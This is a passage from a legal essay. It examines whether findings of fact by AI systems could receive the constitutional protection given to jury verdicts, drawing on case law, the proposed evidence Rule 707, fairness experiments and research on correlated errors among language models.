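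The prima facie version is less certain. The contractor could call his own expert and the gardener, and the jury could believe them. But Hand's auditor worked under a judge's supervision, and the defendant in the later railroad case could use the Commission's own figures to attack its method. If the AI system gives only a conclusion, or reasons that do not reflect how it reached that conclusion, the contractor can dispute the answer but not the method. A court might decide that this is not the full contest *Meeker* required. However, the contractor could rerun the model without the owner's photographs and see whether the finding changed, which nobody could do with an auditor. A statute that gave him access to the system and its error rates would be much safer.

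Evidence that the AI system is more accurate than juries would probably not make the binding version constitutional. Redish and Abdelsalam (2024), in *The Seventh Amendment Right to Jury Trial in the Administrative State*, point to *Curtis v. Loether* (1974), a housing discrimination case. The Supreme Court accepted that juries might cause delay and that prejudiced jurors might deny victims a deserved verdict, but held that neither concern could override the amendment.

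Congress might also tell jurors to accept the AI finding unless it is clearly wrong, which falls between the last two versions. None of these cases settles whether it could, but I expect such a law to fail, because jurors who believed the contractor's expert would still have to find for the owner in a close case. The AI system would then have made the ultimate determination. So where a party has a right to a jury, the Constitution probably rules out giving a model's finding the kind of protection a jury's finding gets.

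### Proposed Rule 707

An AI finding can reach a jury without any special statute if one side offers it as evidence. Expert witnesses who rely on an AI tool must already show that it is reliable. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says there is a gap for other witnesses, because no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

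Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close that gap. In August 2025, the judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a version that applied the reliability standards for experts to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a mixed response. Some commenters saw no need for the rule yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought that "machine-generated" was too broad.

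The committee decided on May 7, 2026, not to advance the rule for now. It redrafted the text to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require advance notice to the other side. Under the new draft, the side offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. A court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances. The owner in the waterproofing dispute might therefore have to pay for an expert on the AI system as well as one on membranes.

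The draft would need another round of public comment, and the committee wanted technology experts to examine it first. It scheduled a symposium for October 2026, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. That estimate may be optimistic. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

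Bellin looks to the hearsay rule for a solution. The committee thought the rule probably did not apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That reason is slightly odd, since courts exclude hearsay largely because the other side cannot cross-examine whoever made the statement. Furman does treat the difficulty as serious. The draft's explanatory note suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

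### When a judge asks a model about a verdict

The re-examination clause applies directly if the AI system is used after the jury has made its finding. Suppose the jury finds that the membrane had gaps, and the trial judge then gives the transcript to a model, which estimates a 90% chance that the contractor's expert was right. The judge still cannot enter judgment for the contractor on that basis, because relying on a model's assessment of the witnesses gives a judge no more power to set aside the jury's finding than relying on his or her own.

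Some uses of a model would be harmless. A judge deciding whether any reasonable jury could have found for the owner might ask a model to list all the testimony in the owner's favor, and then check the list. It would be more dangerous to run a thousand simulated juries and, if they all found for the contractor, treat that as proof that no reasonable jury could disagree. The simulation predicts what people would probably find, but the legal test is what the evidence permits a reasonable person to find. Every simulated jury might prefer the contractor's expert even though it would be reasonable to believe the owner's.

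A model's opinion could have more influence on a motion for a new trial, because the judge may weigh the evidence when deciding one. English judges used to rule from a colleague's report, which gives some support for using a summary, but that colleague had watched the witnesses. A model might also draw on something the jury never heard, such as complaints in its training data about that brand of membrane, and the owner would have had no chance to answer it. If the judge ordered a new trial for a bad reason, the owner would at least get a second jury.

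Judges already use generative AI in their chambers. Pemberton (2026) calls human judgment and final accountability non-negotiable in *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*, an account of a panel of three judges at a software company's conference. That principle is sensible, but a judge who sincerely accepts it could still give too much weight to a model's assessment of a witness.

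### Where there is no right to a jury

Most decisions that people might give to an AI system never reach a federal jury. The Seventh Amendment does not bind state courts, as Redish and Abdelsalam note, so a state that wanted to make AI findings binding in its own courts would have to satisfy its own constitution instead. The amendment also does not govern an insurer that uses a model to decide whether a customer lied on a form. But if the customer sues in federal court for money under the policy, a jury can usually decide the question afresh.

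People can also give up a jury by failing to ask for one in time or by agreeing to arbitration. After *Jarkesy*, some members of Congress proposed letting people accused by an agency choose between the agency's process and a federal court. The Congressional Research Service thinks the decision on the carriers gives this idea some support. Congress could offer a similar choice between a quick AI decision and a jury trial.

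The choice would have to be real, but the Supreme Court tolerates considerable pressure. In *Hof*, it upheld a law that made a losing party post security for the eventual judgment before getting a proper jury. In the carriers' case, it pointed out that criminal defendants may have to choose between pleading guilty and risking a longer sentence at trial.

The right to a jury also depends on what a party asks for. Because the amendment "preserves" the right, courts ask whether an English court of law would have heard a similar claim in 1791. A claim for damages normally qualifies. If the owner in the waterproofing dispute asked only for an order making the contractor redo the wall, a federal judge would find the facts, because the claim would belong to equity, where English judges sat without juries.

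That judge could still seat an advisory jury, which hears the evidence and returns a verdict, but the judge must make separate findings and is free to reject the jury's. If the same jurors gave the same answer on the same evidence in a suit for damages, the re-examination clause would protect it. The protection therefore depends on the jury's legal role as well as on how well its members find facts. Most AI findings resemble an advisory verdict more than an ordinary one, because the official who receives them may learn from them but must make the decision.

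The largest exception for government decisions covers what the Supreme Court calls public rights. The Court has never fully defined them, but the Congressional Research Service lists immigration, public benefits, patents and tax collection among the recognized categories. Agencies can decide these matters without a jury, so the amendment offers little help to someone who loses a benefit because of an automated finding.

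Redish and Abdelsalam argue that the public-rights exception has no principled basis. They say the Court first connected public rights to the Seventh Amendment in 1977, without explaining why one should affect the other. In 2026 the Court agreed to hear *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards*, which concerns penalties and wage claims under a visa program for farm workers. *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*, a Notice & Comment piece by a lawyer whose organization filed a brief against the carriers, says the case directly raises the question of how far the exception extends.

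Even without a jury right, the Constitution's guarantee of due process may limit how final a finding can be. In *Crowell v. Benson* (1932), a case on compensation for injured maritime workers, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Seventh Amendment did not require a jury. But it found the scheme fair partly because courts could refuse to give effect to an official's finding if there was no evidence for it or the hearing had been unfair. A statute that barred even that review of an AI system's findings would probably be vulnerable to a due process challenge.

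## Independence and secrecy: why verdicts are protected

Where nobody has a right to a jury, a legislature or company that wants to protect AI findings has to justify the choice on its merits. The traditional reason for protecting verdicts is political. Judges work for the state, so making them accept jurors' findings of fact limits what the state can do to someone it dislikes.

### Bushell's Case and the Anti-Federalists

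In 1670 a London court tried two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, for unlawful assembly after Penn preached in the street outside a locked meeting house. The jury refused to convict. The court shut the jurors up overnight without food, water or heat, and when they still refused, it fined them forty marks each and jailed them until they paid. Edward Bushell and a few others would not pay, and asked the Court of Common Pleas to release them.

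In Bushell's Case, Chief Justice Vaughan reasoned that two honest people can hear the same witness and reach opposite conclusions, so a judge's disagreement with a verdict did not prove that the jurors had done anything wrong. He also thought that a jury obliged to adopt the judge's view would be useless.

Bushell's Case protected the jurors more than it protected their verdicts. In civil cases, judges could still order a new trial. The re-examination clause limits this gentler kind of control, in which a judge sets aside the jurors' verdict without threatening them.

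The Anti-Federalists wanted civil juries because they distrusted the people who would become judges. One of them, writing as the Federal Farmer, predicted that "the well born" would fill the courts and favor "those of their own description", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Right to a Jury Trial in Civil Cases Part 1* (2022). The English jurist William Blackstone had made a similar point, though he thought the bias was involuntary.

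Hamilton, who opposed a constitutional guarantee of civil juries, conceded in *The Federalist* that they offered some security against corruption. People have more time and opportunity to tamper with a permanent body of magistrates than with a jury, which meets for one case and disbands.

The argument is roughly that judges hold state power and tend to share the outlook of others who hold it, while jurors come from the public. Jurors serve once, which leaves little time to bribe or pressure them, and then return to their own jobs, so no official can promote or dismiss them over a verdict. A rule that makes judges accept jurors' findings therefore moves some power from officials to people officials do not control.

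This argument is most convincing when the government is a party. Hamburger (2025), in *The Value of Jury Rights*, extends it to private lawsuits, arguing that civil remedies carry out government policy whoever brings the case. That seems a stretch for a dispute about a basement wall, where the state probably has no position on the membrane. But Hamburger also makes the more modest claim that ordinary people are likely to see a case very differently from an official, and that could matter as much in a contractor's case as in a Quaker's.

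### When the deployer chooses the model

Suppose the owner in the waterproofing dispute is a housing developer with several hundred contractors. Under its standard contract, every argument about defects goes to an AI system. The developer picked the vendor, wrote the system's instructions and pays the annual bill. The system finds that the membrane had gaps, and the contractor asks a court to look at the file.

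If the court must treat that finding like a verdict, the rule restrains the judge, who is the only person in the dispute who doesn't depend on the developer. The re-examination clause limits a judge's power for the benefit of the parties, but here the same protection would give more power to one party, which would be close to judging its own case.

The developer might answer that its system statistically represents the public, and there is some evidence for this. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked people and twenty-six language models twenty-five legal questions about reasonableness, and found that the models' answers generally tracked the people's. But a developer needs only one model, and it can test all twenty-six on old disputes before choosing. A party to a lawsuit can have some jurors removed, but it cannot test a few hundred and pick the twelve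 it likes best.

The model may also decide every dispute the developer has for years, which gives the developer a reason to adjust it. Hamilton saw a similar problem with juries, because the sheriff who summoned the jurors was a permanent official and perhaps easier to corrupt than the judges. Like the sheriff, the developer selects the fact-finder and so can influence the findings without ever speaking to it.

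Although a model has no career to protect, its vendor has a contract to renew. If the system keeps deciding for contractors, the developer that bought it can change the instructions or buy another system, without having to fine or jail anyone. Vaughan's ruling stopped judges from punishing jurors for disagreeing with them, but it is normal for customers to replace software they find unsatisfactory.

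Some of the developer's influence could be hard to see in any single case. Cox (2026) points out in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that building a machine to make decisions usually means fixing its objectives in advance. The developer might, for example, tell the system to treat a gap in the site diary as a sign of bad work. Each finding would then look like an independent reading of one file, even though the developer had settled a recurring question in its own favor before any dispute began.

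Governments and their suppliers can gain power in the same way. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 27-year-old West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a vendor began using a proprietary algorithm. She could no longer stay in her family home. A federal court ruled for her because the vendor had given no information about the algorithm's factors and no individual reasons for the result. If the court had been required to treat the algorithm's assessment of her needs like a jury's finding, she would have had a much harder case to make against both the agency and its vendor.

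The political argument applies better to a human reviewer who overrides the model. A deployer that marks reviewers down for disagreeing with its system punishes them for their findings, as the court punished Bushell, though more mildly. The comparison is still loose, since most reviewers work for the deployer, handle many files and hope to keep their jobs. Protecting their findings would do little for their independence unless the reviewers themselves were also protected.

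### Exclusion, prejudice and decline

The juries that the Anti-Federalists admired consisted of men, nearly all white and usually with property. Federal law did not make women eligible for every federal jury until 1957. Lawyers in civil cases could remove jurors because of their race until 1991. That year, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Thaddeus Edmonson, a Black construction worker whose opponent had removed Black jurors with two of its three peremptory challenges, which require no stated reason. A jury drawn from one part of society may check officials only when that part objects to what they are doing.

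Jurors can also be prejudiced, as Madison complained before he drafted the clause, and a well-tested model might well be less biased than some juries. That is a good reason not to idealize juries, but it does not make a deployer's model independent. In 1968 Congress widened the jury pool by requiring federal courts to select jurors at random from a fair cross section of the community, but no similar reform makes a system independent of the company that configures it.

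Few federal civil cases reach a jury, which is a more awkward fact for the jury's defenders. The latest annual figures in U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* show 1,182 jury trials among the 407,379 civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025, or about 0.29%. In 1990, the courts held 4,783 jury trials among roughly half as many cases, or about 2.2%.

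Juries are even rarer where the political argument should matter most. A more detailed table, U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*, counts 45,309 cases in 2025 in which the United States was a party. Juries tried 52 of them. That is a very small number, though it understates their role as a check on officials because suits against state and local officials, including the police, usually fall into another category.

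Hamburger has a partial answer. The Constitution guarantees the chance to ask for a jury, and most civil cases would settle anyway. Parties who settle may also be guessing what a jury would have done, so juries could influence many cases they never hear, though the court statistics can't show how large that effect is. The decline in civil jury trials does weaken the claim that civil juries limit official power today, but it gives no reason to transfer their protection to an AI system. A single system could easily make more findings in a week than federal civil juries make in a year.

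### A neutral body

The best defense of the model is that someone other than the deployer could run it. A court or an independent public office could choose the system, fix its version and instructions, publish its test results and pay for it from a general fund. Neither the developer nor the contractor could then change the settings or resubmit the file in the hope of a better answer.

This would remove most of the objection to the developer's system, but it would not reproduce the jury. The office would be permanent and its choice of model would affect every file, so large companies and the government would have a strong reason to lobby it. They would also have time to learn what kinds of evidence the system favors. Hamilton's worry about permanent magistrates would apply to the office more than to any jury.

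The office could reduce that risk by assigning each file at random to one of several systems from different vendors, and by letting the public see how it chose them. One could then reasonably argue for protecting the findings from the parties and from politicians. Protecting them from courts would be harder to justify, because courts would be among the few institutions able to notice that the office had chosen badly. Hamilton relied on a similar check when he argued that anyone who corrupted a jury would usually have to corrupt the judges too, since they could order a new trial.

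### The secrecy of the jury room

Jurors do not usually explain their verdicts, and the law makes it hard to find out how they reached them. In 1785 Lord Mansfield refused to accept evidence from two English jurors who admitted that their jury had decided a case by chance. He would have accepted the same evidence from someone else, such as a person who had watched through a window.

The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar position in *McDonald v. Pless* (1915), a dispute over lawyers' fees. Each juror had apparently written down a figure, and the jury had averaged them. The Court accepted that this was improper but would not let a juror testify about it. It reasoned that losing parties would otherwise pester jurors for evidence of misconduct, and that jurors who expected questions afterward would speak less freely.

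When someone challenges a verdict, Rule 606(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the jurors from testifying about what anyone said in deliberations or why anyone voted as they did. But they may testify that outside information or pressure improperly reached the jury, or that somebody entered the wrong verdict on the form.

These exceptions are narrow. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), a fraud case, jurors reported that others had drunk heavily at lunch, smoked marijuana and used cocaine during the trial. One said the jury was on "one big party". The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the rule barred their testimony because jurors' voluntary drinking and drug use is not an outside influence. The majority said that other safeguards protected the defendants: lawyers question jurors before the trial, the judge and others can see them in court, and jurors can report one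 another before the verdict.

*Warger v. Shauers* (2014) applied the rule to a civil case. A motorcyclist who had lost part of his leg in a crash sued the other driver, and the jury found for the driver. A juror then reported that the foreperson had told the others that her own daughter had caused a fatal accident and that a lawsuit would have ruined the daughter's life. The motorcyclist argued that the foreperson had lied during jury selection about her impartiality. The Court unanimously refused to let him use the juror's account.

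The Supreme Court made an exception to the rule against juror testimony about deliberations in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017). Two jurors reported that a third juror had argued for convicting a man of sexual offenses because he was Mexican, and had dismissed his alibi witness as an illegal immigrant. The Court held that a trial court must be able to consider such testimony when a juror clearly states that he or she relied on racial stereotypes or hostility to convict. The exception rests on the Sixth Amendment, which covers criminal trials, so the Court did not decide whether it extends to civil juries.

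### The argument for parity

Savage, a former juror, calls both juries and AI systems black boxes in *Juries and AI as critical infrastructure*, and the comparison supports a serious argument for treating them alike. A judge can't ask jurors why they believed the owner's expert, but can ask whether a reasonable jury could have believed him. The answer depends on the evidence, so the judge doesn't need to know what happened in the jury room. A reviewer could ask the same question about an AI system's finding without knowing how the system works. If courts can enforce an unexplained verdict that could bankrupt a company, it seems inconsistent to reject an AI finding merely because nobody can explain it.

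Cox adds some support to this argument. Critics of automated decisions often demand an explanation that matches how the machine reached its answer, and she argues that even conscientious human judges do not generally meet this standard. Judges are sometimes unsure what they ought to do, and if they respond rationally to that doubt, their written opinions will not fully reflect it. Her point concerns uncertainty about what is right, so it has less bearing on whether a membrane had gaps. But it suggests that people should not compare AI systems with an imaginary judge who explains everything.

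The parity argument shows that an unexplained finding can be reviewed. It is a much weaker reason to limit that review to whether the evidence could support the finding. Courts limit their review of jury findings in this way largely because looking further would expose jurors to pressure and make them less frank. Examining a model does not make it less frank in later cases.

In the waterproofing dispute, a reviewer could rerun the file with the two experts' reports in the opposite order or with the parties' names removed. If the rerun showed that the system finds for whichever expert it reads first, no sensible person would rely on the original finding, even though it would still pass the test for verdicts.

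*JustEva* (2025) presents a toolkit that applies regression and other statistical methods to language models' answers to legal questions, and reports significant unfairness in current models. Nobody could do the same with a real jury, because it decides a case only once. The defendant in *Peña-Rodriguez* learned about the juror's prejudice only because two other jurors chose to report it. With a model, a tester could change the defendant's nationality and see whether the answer changed.

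Auditing an AI system also creates problems. Parties who can test the system freely may learn to write reports that get favorable results, and the files may contain private information. The deployer has to keep the exact version it used, and testers must run it many times if its answers vary slightly. These are reasons to control who does the testing and how, but they are unlike the reasons for leaving jurors alone.

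Vendors often have another reason for secrecy, which is to stop competitors from copying their product. Katyal calls the use of trade secret claims in such cases "information insulation". A vendor's interest in its code may be legitimate, but it is unrelated to a fact-finder's independence, and a court could usually protect it by restricting who sees the material.

The law also accepts unexplained findings in fewer settings than the parity argument implies. Rule 52 requires a federal judge who tries a case without a jury to state the findings of fact, and agencies normally have to explain their decisions. Even a jury may have to answer specific written questions if the judge asks for a special verdict. The main exception is for jurors, who are ordinary people serving briefly, and a commercial system that decides thousands of files looks much more like an agency. That difference is enough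 to support letting a reviewer test the system as well as read the file. Some lawyers go further and would have reviewers decide opaque findings de novo.

### Do people regard AI adjudication as fair?

Supporters of the jury often add that people accept a decision more readily when other people make it. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested this with two experiments on Americans. In the first, run in September 2020, 1,710 participants each read a story about John Smith, who sought a refund for a camera, bail on a drug charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He always lost. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

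The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants. The table shows the average change in the fairness rating.

| Change in the story | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| People can follow how the decision came about | +0.31 | +0.30 |

So people saw the algorithm as less fair, by about half a point. The camera story comes closest to a pure finding of fact, since it depended on whether the lens had a smudge and whether the photographs were discolored. In that story, the human arbitrator averaged about 3.6 and the algorithm about 3.2. The gap did not differ significantly among the three stories, even though the algorithm in the camera story was only inspecting a lens.

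A hearing raised the algorithm's score about as much as the human's. In the second experiment, an algorithm that held a hearing and reached its decision in a way people could follow would score roughly as well as a human who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". The comparison slightly favors the algorithm, because a human judge could also do both and would then score higher.

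The researchers attributed about 29% of the gap to beliefs about accuracy, 27% to beliefs about thoroughness, and only 2% to the feeling that John had been able to put his case. These figures depend on strong assumptions that the researchers could not check. If they are roughly right, many people object to AI judges because they expect more mistakes, and good evidence of accuracy might change their minds. But the stories had already described both the human and the algorithm as highly accurate, so a bare assurance was evidently not enough. Participants answered before ChatGPT existed, and attitudes may have changed since.

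Reasons can narrow the gap too. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, presented 4,250 people in Germany with decisions about refugee housing, daycare places and university admission. The decisions came with no reasons, general reasons or reasons specific to the applicant. On a seven-point scale, participants rated human decisions more than 0.47 points higher than automated ones when the reasons were general or missing. The difference fell to about 0.2 when the reasons were specific, for example that the daycare centers the mother had chosen were full. A system that, like a jury, gave no reasons would therefore give up one of the easiest ways to make its decisions acceptable.

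But uninformative reasons also raised people's ratings. A sentence saying only that the decision followed the applicable regulations raised ratings of automated decisions by about 0.3 and of human decisions by about 0.4. An institution could improve its ratings this way without making errors easier to spot.

Human involvement has a similar effect. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants in which a human, an algorithm or a human with an algorithm's recommendation decided sentencing, bail and arbitration cases. Adding a human with the final say eliminated the gap in perceived fairness among white and conservative participants and narrowed it among Black liberals, even when that person barely looked at the case. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment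 with 264 participants, likewise found that people rated joint decisions much like human ones and AI decisions as significantly less fair.

The larger study warns of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. The result is worrying for the political argument, because a deployer could win the public's trust by hiring someone to approve its system's findings quickly. The developer in the waterproofing dispute would then appear to have an independent check while still controlling the model, the instructions and the reviewer's salary.

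## Accuracy: independent jurors, judges and copies of a model

A simpler reason to protect a finding is that it is probably right. If a jury or a well-tested AI system finds facts better than the person reviewing its work, letting the reviewer replace its answer will usually make the result less accurate. This argument doesn't depend on distrust of officials, so it could in principle protect a model as well as a jury.

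### The Condorcet jury theorem

The best-known mathematical argument for juries comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in France in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability p of being right, p is more than one-half, and the voters make their mistakes independently. The theorem states that the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. For an odd number of voters n, that chance is:

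P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of voters who answer correctly, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n.

Suppose 11 people read the waterproofing file separately, and each has a 70% chance of being right about the membrane. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which happens about 92% of the time. But if the file is misleading and each reader has only a 40% chance of being right, the theorem implies that the majority is right about 25% of the time, less often than any one reader.

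Voters are independent if knowing that one made a mistake doesn't change the chance that the next made the same mistake. Copies of a model are unlikely to meet that condition. Suppose 11 copies read the file, and in 80% of cases they all cast the same vote, which is right 70% of the time. In the other 20% they vote independently, and the majority is right 92% of the time. Overall, the majority is right in 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 92% of cases, or about 74%. A million copies would raise that to only 76%.

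Unanimity is also much less informative among copies. If 11 independent readers all agreed, they would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The copies all agree in about 80% of cases, and when they do, they are right only about 70% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that a person who sees only the votes cannot tell a unanimously wrong panel from a unanimously right one.

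### How accurate are juries?

Real jurors don't fit the theorem well either, so the 92% figure is not an estimate of how often juries are right. Jurors hear the same witnesses, so a confident but mistaken expert can mislead all of them. They also talk to each other before deciding, and a federal civil jury must normally be unanimous. Deliberation can help, because a juror who noticed that the owner's expert had inspected only one wall can tell the rest. But it can also let one forceful juror lead the others into a mistake.

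Such an estimate is hard to make because usually nobody knows for certain what happened, so researchers have compared juries with judges instead. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked trial judges how they would have decided the cases before their juries. In about 3,500 criminal trials, judge and jury agreed roughly three-quarters of the time. In most of the other trials, the jury acquitted and the judge would have convicted. In civil cases, they agreed about who should win 78% of the time, and neither plaintiffs nor defendants did much better with juries.

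Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues repeated the criminal part of the study in 2005, using roughly 300 trials from four places, and found almost the same rate of agreement. Judges were more likely than juries to convict when the evidence was moderately strong, which may mean only that jurors demand more proof.

Agreement puts an upper limit on accuracy. If judge and jury disagree in 22 of every 100 civil cases, one of them must be wrong in each of those 22, assuming there is a right answer. They therefore average at least 11 errors each, so their average accuracy is at most 89%. It could be much lower, because both may be wrong in some of the 78 cases where they agree. The figures also don't show whether the judge or the jury was right when they disagreed. The re-examination clause usually lets the jury's answer stand in those cases, so accuracy can be only part of the reason for the clause.

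### Copies of one model and panels of several

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) provides direct evidence that copies of a model share their mistakes. The study tested 15 fairly small models, giving 529 estimation questions to teams of up to thirty copies of each. Averaging the answers of thirty copies typically reduced the error by 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been independent and had not leaned in one direction, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

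In the same study, three rounds of debate among the copies reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error essentially unchanged. A panel of copies that deliberated like a jury might therefore reach consensus easily without becoming much more accurate.

Using different models helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 questions, and on 29 of those the answer was wrong.

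A standard formula treats n voters whose errors have an average correlation of r as equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent voters. In the waterproofing example, r is 0.8, so the 11 copies are equivalent to about 1.2 independent voters. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to about 2.2. The same calculation gave about 5.8 for human annotators, which is probably too high because the annotators' own majority defined the right answer. According to *Odds Law* (2026), even a correlation of 0.1 reduces a committee of a thousand to the equivalent of about ten independent voters.

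Other tests have also found that models' errors are correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, so the correlation may persist as models improve.

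None of these tests used disputed evidence from a trial. But their results are consistent enough that an institution should not get extra deference for its system's finding just because ten copies of the system agreed. A neutral public office that used systems from several vendors would be harder to lobby, but it would gain less accuracy than one might expect from the number of systems.

However, a model can be accurate without a panel. If a single model is right 95% of the time, it would be more accurate than 11 independent readers who are right 92% of the time as a group, so evidence of how well individual models judge cases is more important.

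### Good at law, less tested on facts

The best-known experiments on AI judging are mostly about law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 federal judges. Versions of the appeal differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Sympathy somewhat influenced the human judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed.

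Posner described further results in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Human judges deciding which state's or country's law governed a dispute were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without a mistake. Posner was not sure this was a strength. He said that law students also apply rules rigidly and that few people would want them as judges.

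In these experiments, the researchers supplied the facts. A model that never misapplies a rule might still believe the wrong expert about a membrane. The results are a reason to trust an AI system on whether the contract lets the owner withhold the whole $90,000, but much less of a reason to trust it on whether the membrane had gaps. Appeal courts decide questions of law de novo, so the evidence for AI accuracy is strongest where the law gives the first decision-maker the least deference. That makes it harder to argue from this evidence that AI findings should have a jury's protection.

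Even on legal questions, the results depend on how models are tested. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models. The best answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness when writing its own answers. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question could lead a model to interpret the same legal text very differently.

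*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) provides good evidence that models sentence consistently, which is valuable, but its design can't support its suggestion that they can be more accurate than human judges. It used the judges' average sentence as the benchmark, and every model came closer to that average than the judges themselves did. A system that always gave the average sentence would get a perfect score on this test. The result also doesn't show that models can work out what happened.

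The test closest to finding facts from a file is *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), which gave AI systems 300 factual claims with a fixed set of evidence for each. A single AI judge reached a definite verdict on 203 claims and was right on 75% of those. A more elaborate system, in which models played different roles in a hearing, decided only 166 claims and was barely more accurate, at 78%. The experiment ran on one machine, so larger models might well do better, but 75% accuracy would not justify making findings hard to challenge.

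### Simulated jurors

Some researchers have asked models to imitate jurors. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, recruited hundreds of people as mock jurors and asked them to rate how incriminating four pieces of criminal evidence were, on a ten-point scale. They then gave three AI models the same people's demographic profiles and asked for the ratings those jurors would give. (The title refers to an earlier attempt, in which a model invented a juror who turned out to be the manager from *The Office*.)

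| Who gave the rating | Average distance from the human benchmark |
|---|---|
| Human mock jurors | 2.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 |

Claude consistently rated the evidence as weaker than people did, by an average of 2.34 points, while Gemini's ratings were too high by 0.81. The researchers got better results when they trained another model on the mock jurors' answers.

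These models are no longer the best available, and the test measured how well they imitated people, not how accurate they were. If Claude rated a confession as weak evidence and the mock jurors rated it as strong, Claude may have been correct. The study is more useful as a warning to a judge who wants to simulate a jury than as evidence about which fact-finder is better.

A model that imitates jurors well may also copy their faults. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), simulated jurors in controversial criminal cases held on to their first impressions, and their decisions reflected ideology or affinity with the defendant. Psychologists have found the same tendencies in real jurors.

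### Watching the witness

Juries see and hear the witnesses, which seems to give them an advantage over a system that reads documents. In his 2023 report on the federal judiciary, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that much can depend on "a quivering voice" or "a bead of sweat", and that most people still trust humans more than machines to interpret such clues.

Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, accepts that AI systems cannot yet replace trial judges in cases that depend on watching live witnesses. But he cites scholars who argue that watching a witness's demeanor often makes fact-finding less accurate, because it invites stereotyping. A nervous witness may be honest, and the owner's expert may sound calm because he has testified fifty times. Hasday also cites a laboratory experiment in which a language model was better than people at telling true written stories from false ones.

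Live testimony also lets a lawyer ask follow-up questions. In the jury version of the waterproofing dispute, the owner's expert admitted under questioning that he had looked at only one of the four walls. An AI system that reads his written report might miss this, however well it detects lies. When findings depend on conflicting witnesses, a jury's answer probably deserves some extra weight for this reason, but a reviewer with the full transcript has most of the same information.

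### Three ways to show that a machine is more accurate

Hasday, a law professor, describes three ways someone might show that a machine judges more accurately than people do. The easiest to understand is consensus, where everyone concerned accepts that the machine is better. Hasday's example is baseball's automated strike zone, which tracks each pitch and calls it a ball or a strike. Human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong, and even people who dislike the machine concede that it is more accurate.

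Hasday expresses the condition for consensus as a formula. Out of every 100 cases, let A be the number that all fully informed judges would decide the same way, and B the number on which they would still disagree. Let C be the human error rate on the clear cases and D the machine's error rate on them. A consensus can form if:

A × (C − D) > B

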